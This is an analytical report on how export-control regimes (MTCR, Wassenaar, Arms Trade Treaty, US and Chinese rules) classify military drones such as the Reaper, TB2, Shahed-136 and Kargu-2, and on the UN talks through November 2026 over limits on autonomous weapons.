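The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987, is an informal understanding, not a treaty. According to the MTCR, it has no secretariat and no way of verifying compliance, and each government decides on its own exports. Its strictest rules apply to "Category I", which includes missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Its guidelines create a "strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever their purpose, and partners may not export factories for them. Governments decide case by case on Category II exports, which include drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload and many engines, sensors and other parts.

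The thresholds come from nuclear planning. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes an account of a Pentagon working group that met in 1983. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that a new nuclear power's lightest warhead would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group took the 300 km from Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that the lesser category exists because chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than nuclear ones.

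The Wassenaar Arrangement, also voluntary, dates from 1996 and has 42 members. They agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, and tell each other about some of their sales and refusals to sell. The lists include drones of any size designed for military use, whether or not a person flies them.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the only one of the three that is legally binding. A party must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. It must also assess the risk of other serious violations of the law of war. The treaty has no separate category for drones, so they count as combat aircraft or missiles. Its minimum definition of a missile, taken from a UN arms register, covers only those with a range of at least 25 km, so a party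 could leave out a loitering munition with a shorter range.

| Exporter | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not a partner, but follows the guidelines | Not a member, but has agreed to follow parts of it | Signed, not ratified |
| Turkey | Partner since 1997 | Member | Signed, not ratified |
| Iran | Not a partner | Not a member | Not signed |
| China | Not a partner; has promised to follow the guidelines | Not a member | Party since 2020 |

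Turkey has been an MTCR partner for almost thirty years, and NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, lists it as a member of both voluntary regimes. Yet accounts of the drone trade often treat it as an outsider. Dent and Rumley (2025), for example, in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, contrast American restraint under the MTCR with China, Turkey and others, which they say "have had no such scruples". Israel follows the MTCR guidelines without being a partner, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. China promised in 1992 to follow them too. It applied to join in 2004, but the partners rejected it over concerns about what Chinese entities were still supplying to other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

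Russia and Ukraine are both MTCR partners. Since the partners decide by consensus, Russia can block any change to the rules.

### Sorting five weapons

To classify a drone under the MTCR, an official has to establish its range and payload. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the farthest the drone can fly one way on full fuel, at its most efficient speed and in still air, regardless of any limit imposed by the radio link. Payload means everything the drone carries that is not needed to keep it flying, including weapons and, for a reusable drone, sensors.

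The TB2's crew can control it only within about 150 km, half the MTCR range threshold, but the range test counts how far the drone can fly. The TB2 can stay up for 27 hours, and at a cruising speed of about 130 km/h it would cover some 3,500 km, well over the threshold. It still belongs in Category II because it carries less than 100 kg. Officials must also consider whether a drone could carry more if it took less fuel. This makes no difference for the Shahed-136 or the Harop, because the total weight of each is well under the 500 kg payload threshold.

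| Weapon | Range of 300 km? | Payload of 500 kg? | MTCR treatment | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Yes, about 1,850 km | Yes, about 1,700 kg | Category I | The remote crew |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Yes, about 3,500 km | No, under 100 kg | Category II | The remote crew |
| Shahed-136 (original) | Yes, about 2,000 km | No, a warhead of 40 to 50 kg | Category II | Planners, before launch |
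| Harop | Yes, at least 600 km | No, a warhead of about 20 kg | Category II | The operator; possibly the machine in radar-homing mode |
| Kargu-2 | No, about 10 km | No, a warhead of at most 1.3 kg | Not covered | The operator in manual use; unclear in the advertised recognition mode |

The MTCR's strictest rules apply to the MQ-9, whose crew watches the target and decides when to fire, but none of its rules apply to the Kargu-2, whose maker has advertised fully autonomous attacks. The Kargu-2 is still a military product on the Wassenaar lists, so Turkey is supposed to license its export, but Turkey alone decides whether to grant the license.

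Neither test depends on who chooses the target. A mode that let a TB2 attack vehicles without its crew's approval would not change its range or payload. The guidelines also list six factors for governments to weigh, but human approval of attacks is not one of them. The factors are the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the sale could help those programmes, the intended use, other international agreements and the risk of diversion to terrorists.

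One entry in the annex does mention autonomy. It covers drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, which could be pesticide or a chemical weapon. The drone must either have "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" or be one that a person can fly beyond direct sight. The entry treats these two capabilities as equivalent, and it applies to how a drone flies, not how it chooses targets.

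The annex may cover some targeting software indirectly. It controls software that coordinates several subsystems of a drone with a range of 300 km or more, which could include a program that steers a TB2 by its camera. An exporter with approval for the drone may send bug fixes under that approval, provided they do not otherwise improve the drone's capability. A government could therefore insist on reviewing an update that added target selection. But it would depend on the seller to declare the update, and the rule would not apply to short-range weapons like the Kargu-2.

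MTCR membership has not stopped Turkey from selling larger drones either. Baykar advertises a payload of about 1,500 kg for the Akinci, which puts it in Category I. The company's many export contracts for the drone are hard to reconcile with the MTCR guideline that members approve such exports only on "rare occasions". Its plan to produce the Akinci in Indonesia also fits poorly with the ban on exporting factories. Turkey could argue that local assembly is not a complete factory, and the MTCR has no body to rule on this.

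### How the United States reclassified large drones

For years the United States applied the MTCR more strictly than the text required. Wilson and Swope (2025) write in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that the United States turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even towards close allies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists only France, Italy, Germany and Britain as recipients of American Category I drones.

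From 2017 the United States proposed rule changes to its MTCR partners, including one in March 2018 to move some slower drones into Category II. The partners did not adopt it, so on 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that the United States alone would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. This removed the presumption of denial for those drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) names the Reaper among them. President Biden kept this policy.

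On 7 January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a memorandum telling officials to be more flexible about exporting Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls of their own. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the memorandum still ruled out exports of complete production facilities. CSIS says that the presumption of denial also remained, and doubts that officials had meaningfully put the change into practice.

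The second Trump administration then took drones out of the missile rules. Since 15 September 2025, the State Department has reviewed drone export requests case by case, without presuming denial, much as it does for crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

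The 2020 policy had already freed the Reaper from the presumption of denial, but CSIS explains that it left the details to the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which added delays and conditions. The 2025 policy moves the decision into a process built for selling weapons. The United States could still approve sales under the older policy, as it did for Qatar's purchase of MQ-9Bs in March 2025, six months before the new policy.

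The United States has since loosened its rules for smaller civilian drones as well. A final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, took effect on 13 August 2026 and raised the flight time at which national-security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours. According to the law firm Steptoe, a drone below that limit with a range under 300 km can now be exported to most countries without a licence. Stricter rules still apply if it carries certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, or if the buyer is a military user in a restricted country.

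The August rule also has a test that could cover autonomous targeting. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, says that officials should consider stricter military controls for a drone with at least one feature that a civilian version would not normally have. Software that recognises tanks would seem to meet this description. But so would a camouflage-coloured case made for an army, and the software would count whether or not a person had to approve the attack.

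### Is it better to sell or to refuse?

Supporters of looser rules argue that the 1987 thresholds restrict the wrong systems. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, an American official's defence of the 2020 policy from New Paradigms Forum, says that many modern drones meet the thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range without posing the nuclear threat that the MTCR was meant to address. The rules also exempt crewed aircraft, so the United States can sell an F-16 without any presumption of denial, even though it carries more and flies much faster than a Reaper.

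Their other main argument is that refusing a sale doesn't remove the demand. CSIS contends that American restraint encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China. It adds that China sells drones without the restrictions on use that the United States attaches. American contracts forbid resale without permission, and officials monitor how buyers use some of the weapons. A government that buys from China instead may face less supervision than if Washington had agreed to sell.

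This argument is sound for some buyers, but CSIS applies it too broadly. Israel was building drones before the MTCR existed, and Turkey's search for its own weapons began with the American embargo of the 1970s. CSIS also attributes Ukraine's use of Turkish drones in February 2022 to MTCR limits on American ones. Price must have mattered too, since an American Reaper costs about four times as much as a Turkish TB2.

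Opponents worry that if a major partner reinterprets the MTCR's rules for its own convenience, other exporters will do the same, because the regime depends on voluntary restraint. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned in 2018 that weaker drone controls could later justify weaker controls on missiles. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that the 2020 policy would win many customers. She told reporters that the market was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I, and trade figures since then largely support her view.

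Another objection concerns human rights. Kimball notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two likely beneficiaries in 2020, had carried out air strikes against civilian targets in Yemen. Contract conditions help only if the seller enforces them. Dent and Rumley support the 2025 change but want clear limits on who can buy which drones and strong oversight afterwards, and they found neither in the announcement.

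The fighter-aircraft comparison fits the Reaper well but not every drone. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. A rule that treats all uncrewed aircraft like fighters could therefore be too loose for drones like the Shahed. A Reaper's crew selects its targets, so the American dispute over selling it has been about who may own large drones and hardly about autonomy.

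### American refusals and Chinese replacements

Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq all bought Chinese drones, and Dent and Rumley link the turn to outside suppliers with repeated American refusals to sell. Statistical work by Horowitz and colleagues on Chinese exports supports this link. The refusals redirected the trade and probably also delayed it by some years, because Gulf governments had asked for American drones before China had comparable ones to sell.

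Saudi Arabia and the UAE were disappointed with their Chinese drones, so the American refusals also kept better aircraft from them for several years. Advocates of looser rules tend to leave this out. But an American contract would have forbidden Gulf states to pass their drones on for use in other wars, as they appear to have done with some Chinese ones, though the United States might not have enforced the ban.

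China's promise to follow the MTCR guidelines did not prevent these sales. Most of the drones probably fell into Category II, where the guidelines leave the decision to the exporter. China reportedly advertises a weapons load of 480 kg for its Wing Loong II, just under the Category I threshold, although the MTCR also counts sensors as payload. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China and the UAE have exported Category I drones, but an Emirati official told the Service in 2018 that the UAE neither produced nor exported such drones.

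### Canada and the TB2's camera

Canada tried to restrict a part instead of a whole aircraft. The TB2 originally used a camera and laser designator from L3Harris Wescam, a company in Ontario. In October 2020, during the Nagorno-Karabakh war, Canada suspended the export permits for this equipment while investigating whether Azerbaijan was using it. The following April, Canada cancelled 29 permits after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about where the cameras would go.

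The suspension came too late to affect the war because the drones over Nagorno-Karabakh already had their cameras. It also did not stop Turkish production. The Turkish company Aselsan had been developing a similar camera, and in November 2020, about a month after the suspension, Baykar test-fired a missile from a TB2 fitted with that camera. The number of countries flying the TB2 then rose faster than ever.

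Canada therefore stopped its own exports and redirected the business to Aselsan, a Turkish supplier, which gained a guaranteed customer. Baykar must have spent some money testing and fitting a new camera, and the first deliveries may have slipped, but neither effect is visible in the sales record. By the time Canada eased its restrictions in early 2024, after Turkey had approved Sweden's membership of NATO, Turkey no longer depended on the Canadian camera.

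Restricting exports of a drone component can work only while the buyer has no alternative. The camera was a doubtful choice if the aim was to protect civilians, because the TB2's crew uses it both to find targets and to see who is near them. A poorer replacement could have made strikes less frequent but more dangerous to bystanders, though there is no good evidence that this happened.

### The embargo on Libya

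The Security Council banned arms shipments to Libya in 2011. UN experts called the embargo "totally ineffective" in the 2021 report that described the Kargu-2. Turkey and the UAE armed opposite sides, and Russia, which could veto any new measure in the Council, sent aircraft too.

Enforcement at sea depended on the cooperation of the states under suspicion. In November 2020 a German naval team, working for the European Union, boarded the Turkish cargo ship *Roseline A* to look for weapons. Turkey objected, and the team broke off the search. European ships also could not inspect cargo that arrived by air.

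The UN arms embargo on Libya failed to stop the trade and may not have delayed it much. Suppliers had to hide shipments or escort them with warships, which presumably raised their costs. The embargo's more useful effect was to create a panel with a mandate to document weapons. Without the embargo, the UN would have had no reason to catalogue the drones there.

### UN limits on Iran and sanctions on parts

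In Iran's case, the MTCR list temporarily had legal force. Until 18 October 2023, Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, required Council approval before any state bought items on that list from Iran. A separate, broader ban on Iranian arms exports had already expired in October 2020.

The first Shaheds reached Russia in August 2022, when only the missile-related limits in UN Security Council Resolution 2231 still applied to Iran's arms exports. Britain, France and the United States argued that the shipments broke the resolution because the Shahed-136 can fly more than 300 km, which places it in Category II of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Iran and Russia rejected this. Russia could veto any action by the Council, and the shipments continued. By the time the limits expired in 2023, Russia was already building its own copies.

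The UN restrictions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the nuclear deal. Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid. Even if both had complied, a ban on Iranian exports would have done little to reduce Russia's supply by then, because the factory at Alabuga no longer depended on Iranian aircraft. The Category I rules forbid exporting production facilities, but they didn't cover the Shahed because its warhead was too small.

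Western governments also tried to cut off the supply of parts. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned the sale of many electronic components to Russia. In early 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chips that could end up in Iranian drones, including some made abroad with American technology. Investigators have still found foreign processors in new Russian weapons. Small computers and chips pass through many distributors, so a maker may not know who the final buyer was.

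These finds show that parts get past the sanctions, but smuggled parts cost more and may arrive late, and Russian factories have had to redesign drones around whatever they could get. The added cost matters more for cheap drones. If a $500 computer cost $1,500 on the black market, the extra $1,000 would add only 2% to the price of a $50,000 Shahed but would triple the price of a $500 FPV drone. Sanctions on processors may therefore do more to hold back onboard image recognition in cheap drones than in expensive ones. This would apply much less to the cheapest guidance modules.

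The sanctions on parts have probably raised costs and shifted purchases, especially to China. They have not stopped production, and Alabuga's output grew far beyond its original target while the sanctions were in force.

### China's controls on drones and parts

China makes so many drone parts that it can restrict the trade more than any other country. It began to limit exports of some drones and components in 2023 and revised its list of restricted items in 2024. Russian drone makers kept getting Chinese parts despite the early controls, although the controls may have raised Russia's costs.

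In August 2026 China began strict individual reviews of exports of drones, key components and related technology to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* describes this as closer scrutiny rather than a complete ban, and notes that American manufacturers that depend on Chinese engines, batteries and cameras could have trouble getting supplies.

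Wider rules took effect on 18 November 2026. The official text, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026), requires a licence for:

- autopilots specially designed for drones, and certain technology for stabilising cameras and using payloads;
- drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least three hours, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also handle gusts of 46.3 km/h;
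- drones with a range of at least 300 km;
- specially designed engines with more than 16 kW of continuous power, or jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust;
- powerful onboard radios for the controlled drones, and radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten aircraft.

Some of these limits cover parts that Russia needs. The Shahed-136's engine produces about 37 kW, more than twice the limit. BlackSeaNews reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said the rules covered some of the components in Russian strike drones. But the rules cover an engine only if its maker designed it specially for drones, so an exporter might claim that it was meant for light aircraft. Many FPV drones fly for less than 30 minutes, so the rules for complete drones don't cover them, even though they may contain a controlled autopilot.

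The Russian newspaper Kommersant describes China's package as a restriction on "autonomous flight" technology. This is accurate for the autopilots, which keep a drone on course, but the package does not control software that selects targets. The limit on stations that control more than ten aircraft comes closer to regulating human oversight than either of the MTCR's thresholds, because it affects how many drones one person has to watch. But it applies to the radio, and would allow ten drones that attack without anyone's approval.

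China's rules also loosen some controls. Chen (2026) writes in the state-run Global Times article *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that they simplify exports of some products now common in civilian use. China's limit for spraying drones is 80 litres, four times the MTCR's.

The rules are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to measure their effect. Much will depend on who gets licences. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that China will approve applications that meet its requirements. China could approve engines for Russia and refuse them to Ukraine or the United States without changing the rules. Falling Russian output, higher engine prices or newly recovered wrecks that show a switch to other suppliers would suggest that the rules were hurting Russia.

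China's controls on sales to the United States may already be helping other manufacturers. On 13 August 2026, about a week after China tightened them, the US government announced tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones and components, with relief for companies that build factories in the United States. If those factories succeed, China will have helped create new competitors, much as Canada did when it stopped selling cameras to Turkey.

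## Have states accepted limits on autonomous weapons?

States have accepted general principles for autonomous weapons, but no binding rule specific to them. Export regimes classify drones by range and payload, so limits on autonomy have to come from the law of war, a new treaty or a government's own policy. Governments have been discussing a treaty since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend another two years drafting a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

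### From the first talks to the guiding principles

Most of the talks have taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them.

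In 2019 the parties endorsed guiding principles that the experts had drafted. The Arms Control Association reported that, under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. The crew of an Israeli Harpy is responsible for launching it even though nobody approves which radar it attacks, so a government could endorse the principles and still make, sell and use such a weapon. This may be why countries with very different aims all agreed to the principles. At the time, 30 states wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

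The parties could have started treaty negotiations at their review conference in December 2021. According to Fortune (2021), the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those that opposed any binding limits, and the parties agreed only to keep talking. A campaigner quoted in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) expected countries such as Austria and New Zealand to begin negotiating outside the UN. Five years later, both countries were still seeking a protocol within the CCW.

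### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new law. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution every autumn since then.

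| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No figure |

The states' requests became more demanding between 2023 and 2026, but few supporters dropped out. In 2023 they cited an "urgent need" to address the risks of autonomous weapons, Computer Weekly reported. In 2024 they arranged talks in New York that every UN member could join, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 they urged the CCW to finish the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October 2026 they called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*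 (2026), a Japanese news report.

The five opponents in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. American policy had hardened by then. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, when its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

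The resolution that 163 states voted for is a recommendation, so their votes did not commit them to limits. A government can also support negotiations without promising to sign what comes out of them. Fewer states have backed a binding treaty, though their number grew quickly in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour of negotiations at the start of an expert session in March and over 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. By September the number was 76, including 70 of the CCW's parties, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

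In November the count of states backing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons reached 98. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* presents all of them as supporters, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Some may therefore have said only that they would not oppose negotiations. If all 98 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), they would make up more than three-quarters of its members.

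### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts had been working since 2023 on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that their draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss Guterres's deadline.

The experts adopted their final report in early September. In it they describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can kill and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. They exclude cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

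That exclusion leaves out some of the weapons now spreading. The original Shahed-136 would fall outside the description because planners choose its target before launch. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked would also fall outside, even if the pilot can no longer stop it. The Harpy in its basic mode would fall inside because its crew doesn't decide which radar it attacks or when, and its warhead can kill the people operating the radar. The Russian Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify because people chose the petrol station but the software chose the propane tank, and either could be the "specific target".

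The experts recommend, among other measures, a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on target types and on an operation's length, area and scale. People should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and they cannot shift responsibility for an attack onto the machine.

Limits on time and area make sense for loitering munitions, some of which can search for hours. But the experts set no maximum for either, so a government could describe almost any mission as suitably limited. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others also had passages removed. The final version no longer covers design and development, and it no longer mentions ethics, whether a weapon is predictable and reliable, or whether people can explain and trace what it does. Leaving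 out design is a serious omission because a weapon's design largely determines what its crew can control.

According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on what to ban. Human Rights Watch was also disappointed but considered the report a good enough basis for negotiations.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

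Governments disagreed about what the experts should do next. The United States proposed a non-binding text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. A third proposal, which most states supported early in the week, would have allowed two years for a protocol.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
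| Seven-state group | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the third proposal was cut back. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the parties were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate"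 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The parties gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. The experts will examine how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states follow it, and whether it needs further development. They must also recommend the text's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their first session starts on 1 March 2027, and their report is due at the parties' 2028 meeting.

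The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does go further than the last one, because the experts now have to write a text rather than collect elements for one. But any party can still block the text or its adoption as a protocol, so a binding rule is now possible but not much more likely.

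Accounts differ on who was to blame for the softer wording. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russia, and Løvold's account of the last night supports this. Jurist blames both Russia and the United States. The United States had ruled out a binding text in its paper two weeks earlier, so there might have been no treaty even if Russia had given way on the word "negotiate".

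Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Rauf thinks whether they do so depends on what the experts achieve by 2028 and on whether supporters have the will to act. Supporters could then agree on stricter rules, but probably without Russia, the United States or Israel. A CCW protocol would also bind only the states that join it, and states can leave either kind of agreement. Al-Monitor notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they feel threatened by Russia.

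### Is the existing law of war enough?

The United States and Russia both argue that the law of war already regulates autonomous weapons. Its rules on protecting civilians apply to every weapon, so the law forbids commanders to launch a weapon anywhere they cannot expect it to meet those rules.

In its November paper, the United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

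In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC repeats its argument that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. But the law requires judgments about these things, such as how many civilians are near a particular truck. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest.

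The main disagreement is about whether a judgment made at launch can still be good enough when the weapon strikes. It probably can if a munition searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but probably not if it searches a town for six hours. Supporters of the existing law can answer that it already forbids the second attack, and they may well be right. But the law leaves each commander to decide where to draw the line between these cases, and under pressure they will draw it in different places.

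More specific rules would make violations easier to recognise. If investigators could get the launch orders, they could check them against a time limit. They could also check the target profiles in a recovered weapon against a ban on attacking people, much as Ukrainian investigators found software for recognising propane tanks in the Molniya drones. New rules would not solve the problem in Libya, where nobody had the records to show how the weapon had chosen its target.

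States have added a specific ban to general law before. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them, even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol containing the ban. This precedent is not very encouraging, however, because armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, and a drone that can finish an attack despite jamming is far more useful to them.

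### Where the exporters stand

The positions of the four exporters fit what they sell only in part. All four abstained in the First Committee's first vote, in 2023.

| Exporter | Position since then | Relevant exports |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Voted against the October 2026 resolution | Harpy, which selects radars by itself; Harop, normally operator-guided |
| Turkey | Not among the five opponents in 2026 | Remotely crewed TB2; Kargu, advertised both as operator-controlled and as autonomous |
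| Iran | Not among the five opponents in 2026; not a party to the CCW | Shahed-136, which in its original form flies to preset coordinates |
| China | Abstained in 2026; favours a very narrow ban | Remotely crewed armed drones; Blowfish, advertised as autonomous |

Israel's opposition is the easiest to connect with its arms exports, since a broad treaty could restrict the Harpy. Israel has also opposed UN resolutions on military AI in general, so protecting the Harpy is probably not its only motive.

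A rule against machines choosing targets would not affect the TB2, which earns Turkey much more than the Kargu does. But the rule could prohibit the swarm attacks that the Kargu's maker, STM, has begun to demonstrate.

Iran could support a ban without giving up much, because the original Shahed cannot select targets. Iran also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members called for a binding agreement before the November conference. The ban would restrict the customers who add cameras and recognition software to the drone, and Russia, the largest of them, opposes it. A new CCW protocol would not bind Iran unless it first joined the convention.

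China's position is the most unusual. In a 2018 working paper for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it meant: they are lethal, they carry out their entire task without human involvement, they cannot be stopped once started, they kill and injure regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

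A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover hardly any existing weapon. A basic Harpy operates without human control and its crew may be unable to stop it, but it attacks only certain radar signals and does not learn. China's copy, the ASN-301, would presumably be exempt for the same reasons. A maker could also avoid the ban by adding an abort button, even if the button worked only while the radio link did. The fourth feature describes an indiscriminate weapon, which the law of war already prohibits. China could therefore support a ban and continue to sell every drone it is known to export.

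A ban on weapons that no army wants would not restrain the ones armies are buying, although states might agree on a narrow ban sooner and could extend it later. SIPRI reports a related dispute among the experts in which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons, while most states wanted to delete it. Keeping it could let a government argue that a weapon aimed only at equipment falls outside the rules.

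European governments disagree about limits on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the seven-state group, while Britain opposed binding limits in 2021. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries suggested a compromise that would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all others. The scope of the ban would depend on what counts as control, because even a weapon that picks its own targets usually has a commander who ordered its launch.

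### Limits that states set for themselves

The best-known national policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

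The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It also applies only to the American military, so it does not control what a foreign buyer does with an American drone. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the 2023 version or how strictly it applies the directive. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and a later law requires it to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports could eventually show whether the reviews have any effect.

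On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected conditions set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch sees this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. The dispute is worrying but does not prove this, because a military can reject a supplier's rules and still maintain safeguards of its own.

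In 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Israel, Turkey and Ukraine but not China, Russia or Iran. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems and make sure they can switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether they comply. Israel and Turkey could endorse it without withdrawing the Harpy or the Kargu from sale.

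According to Just Security, the Netherlands started a separate series of summits on military AI, open to every country except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because it had invaded Ukraine. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

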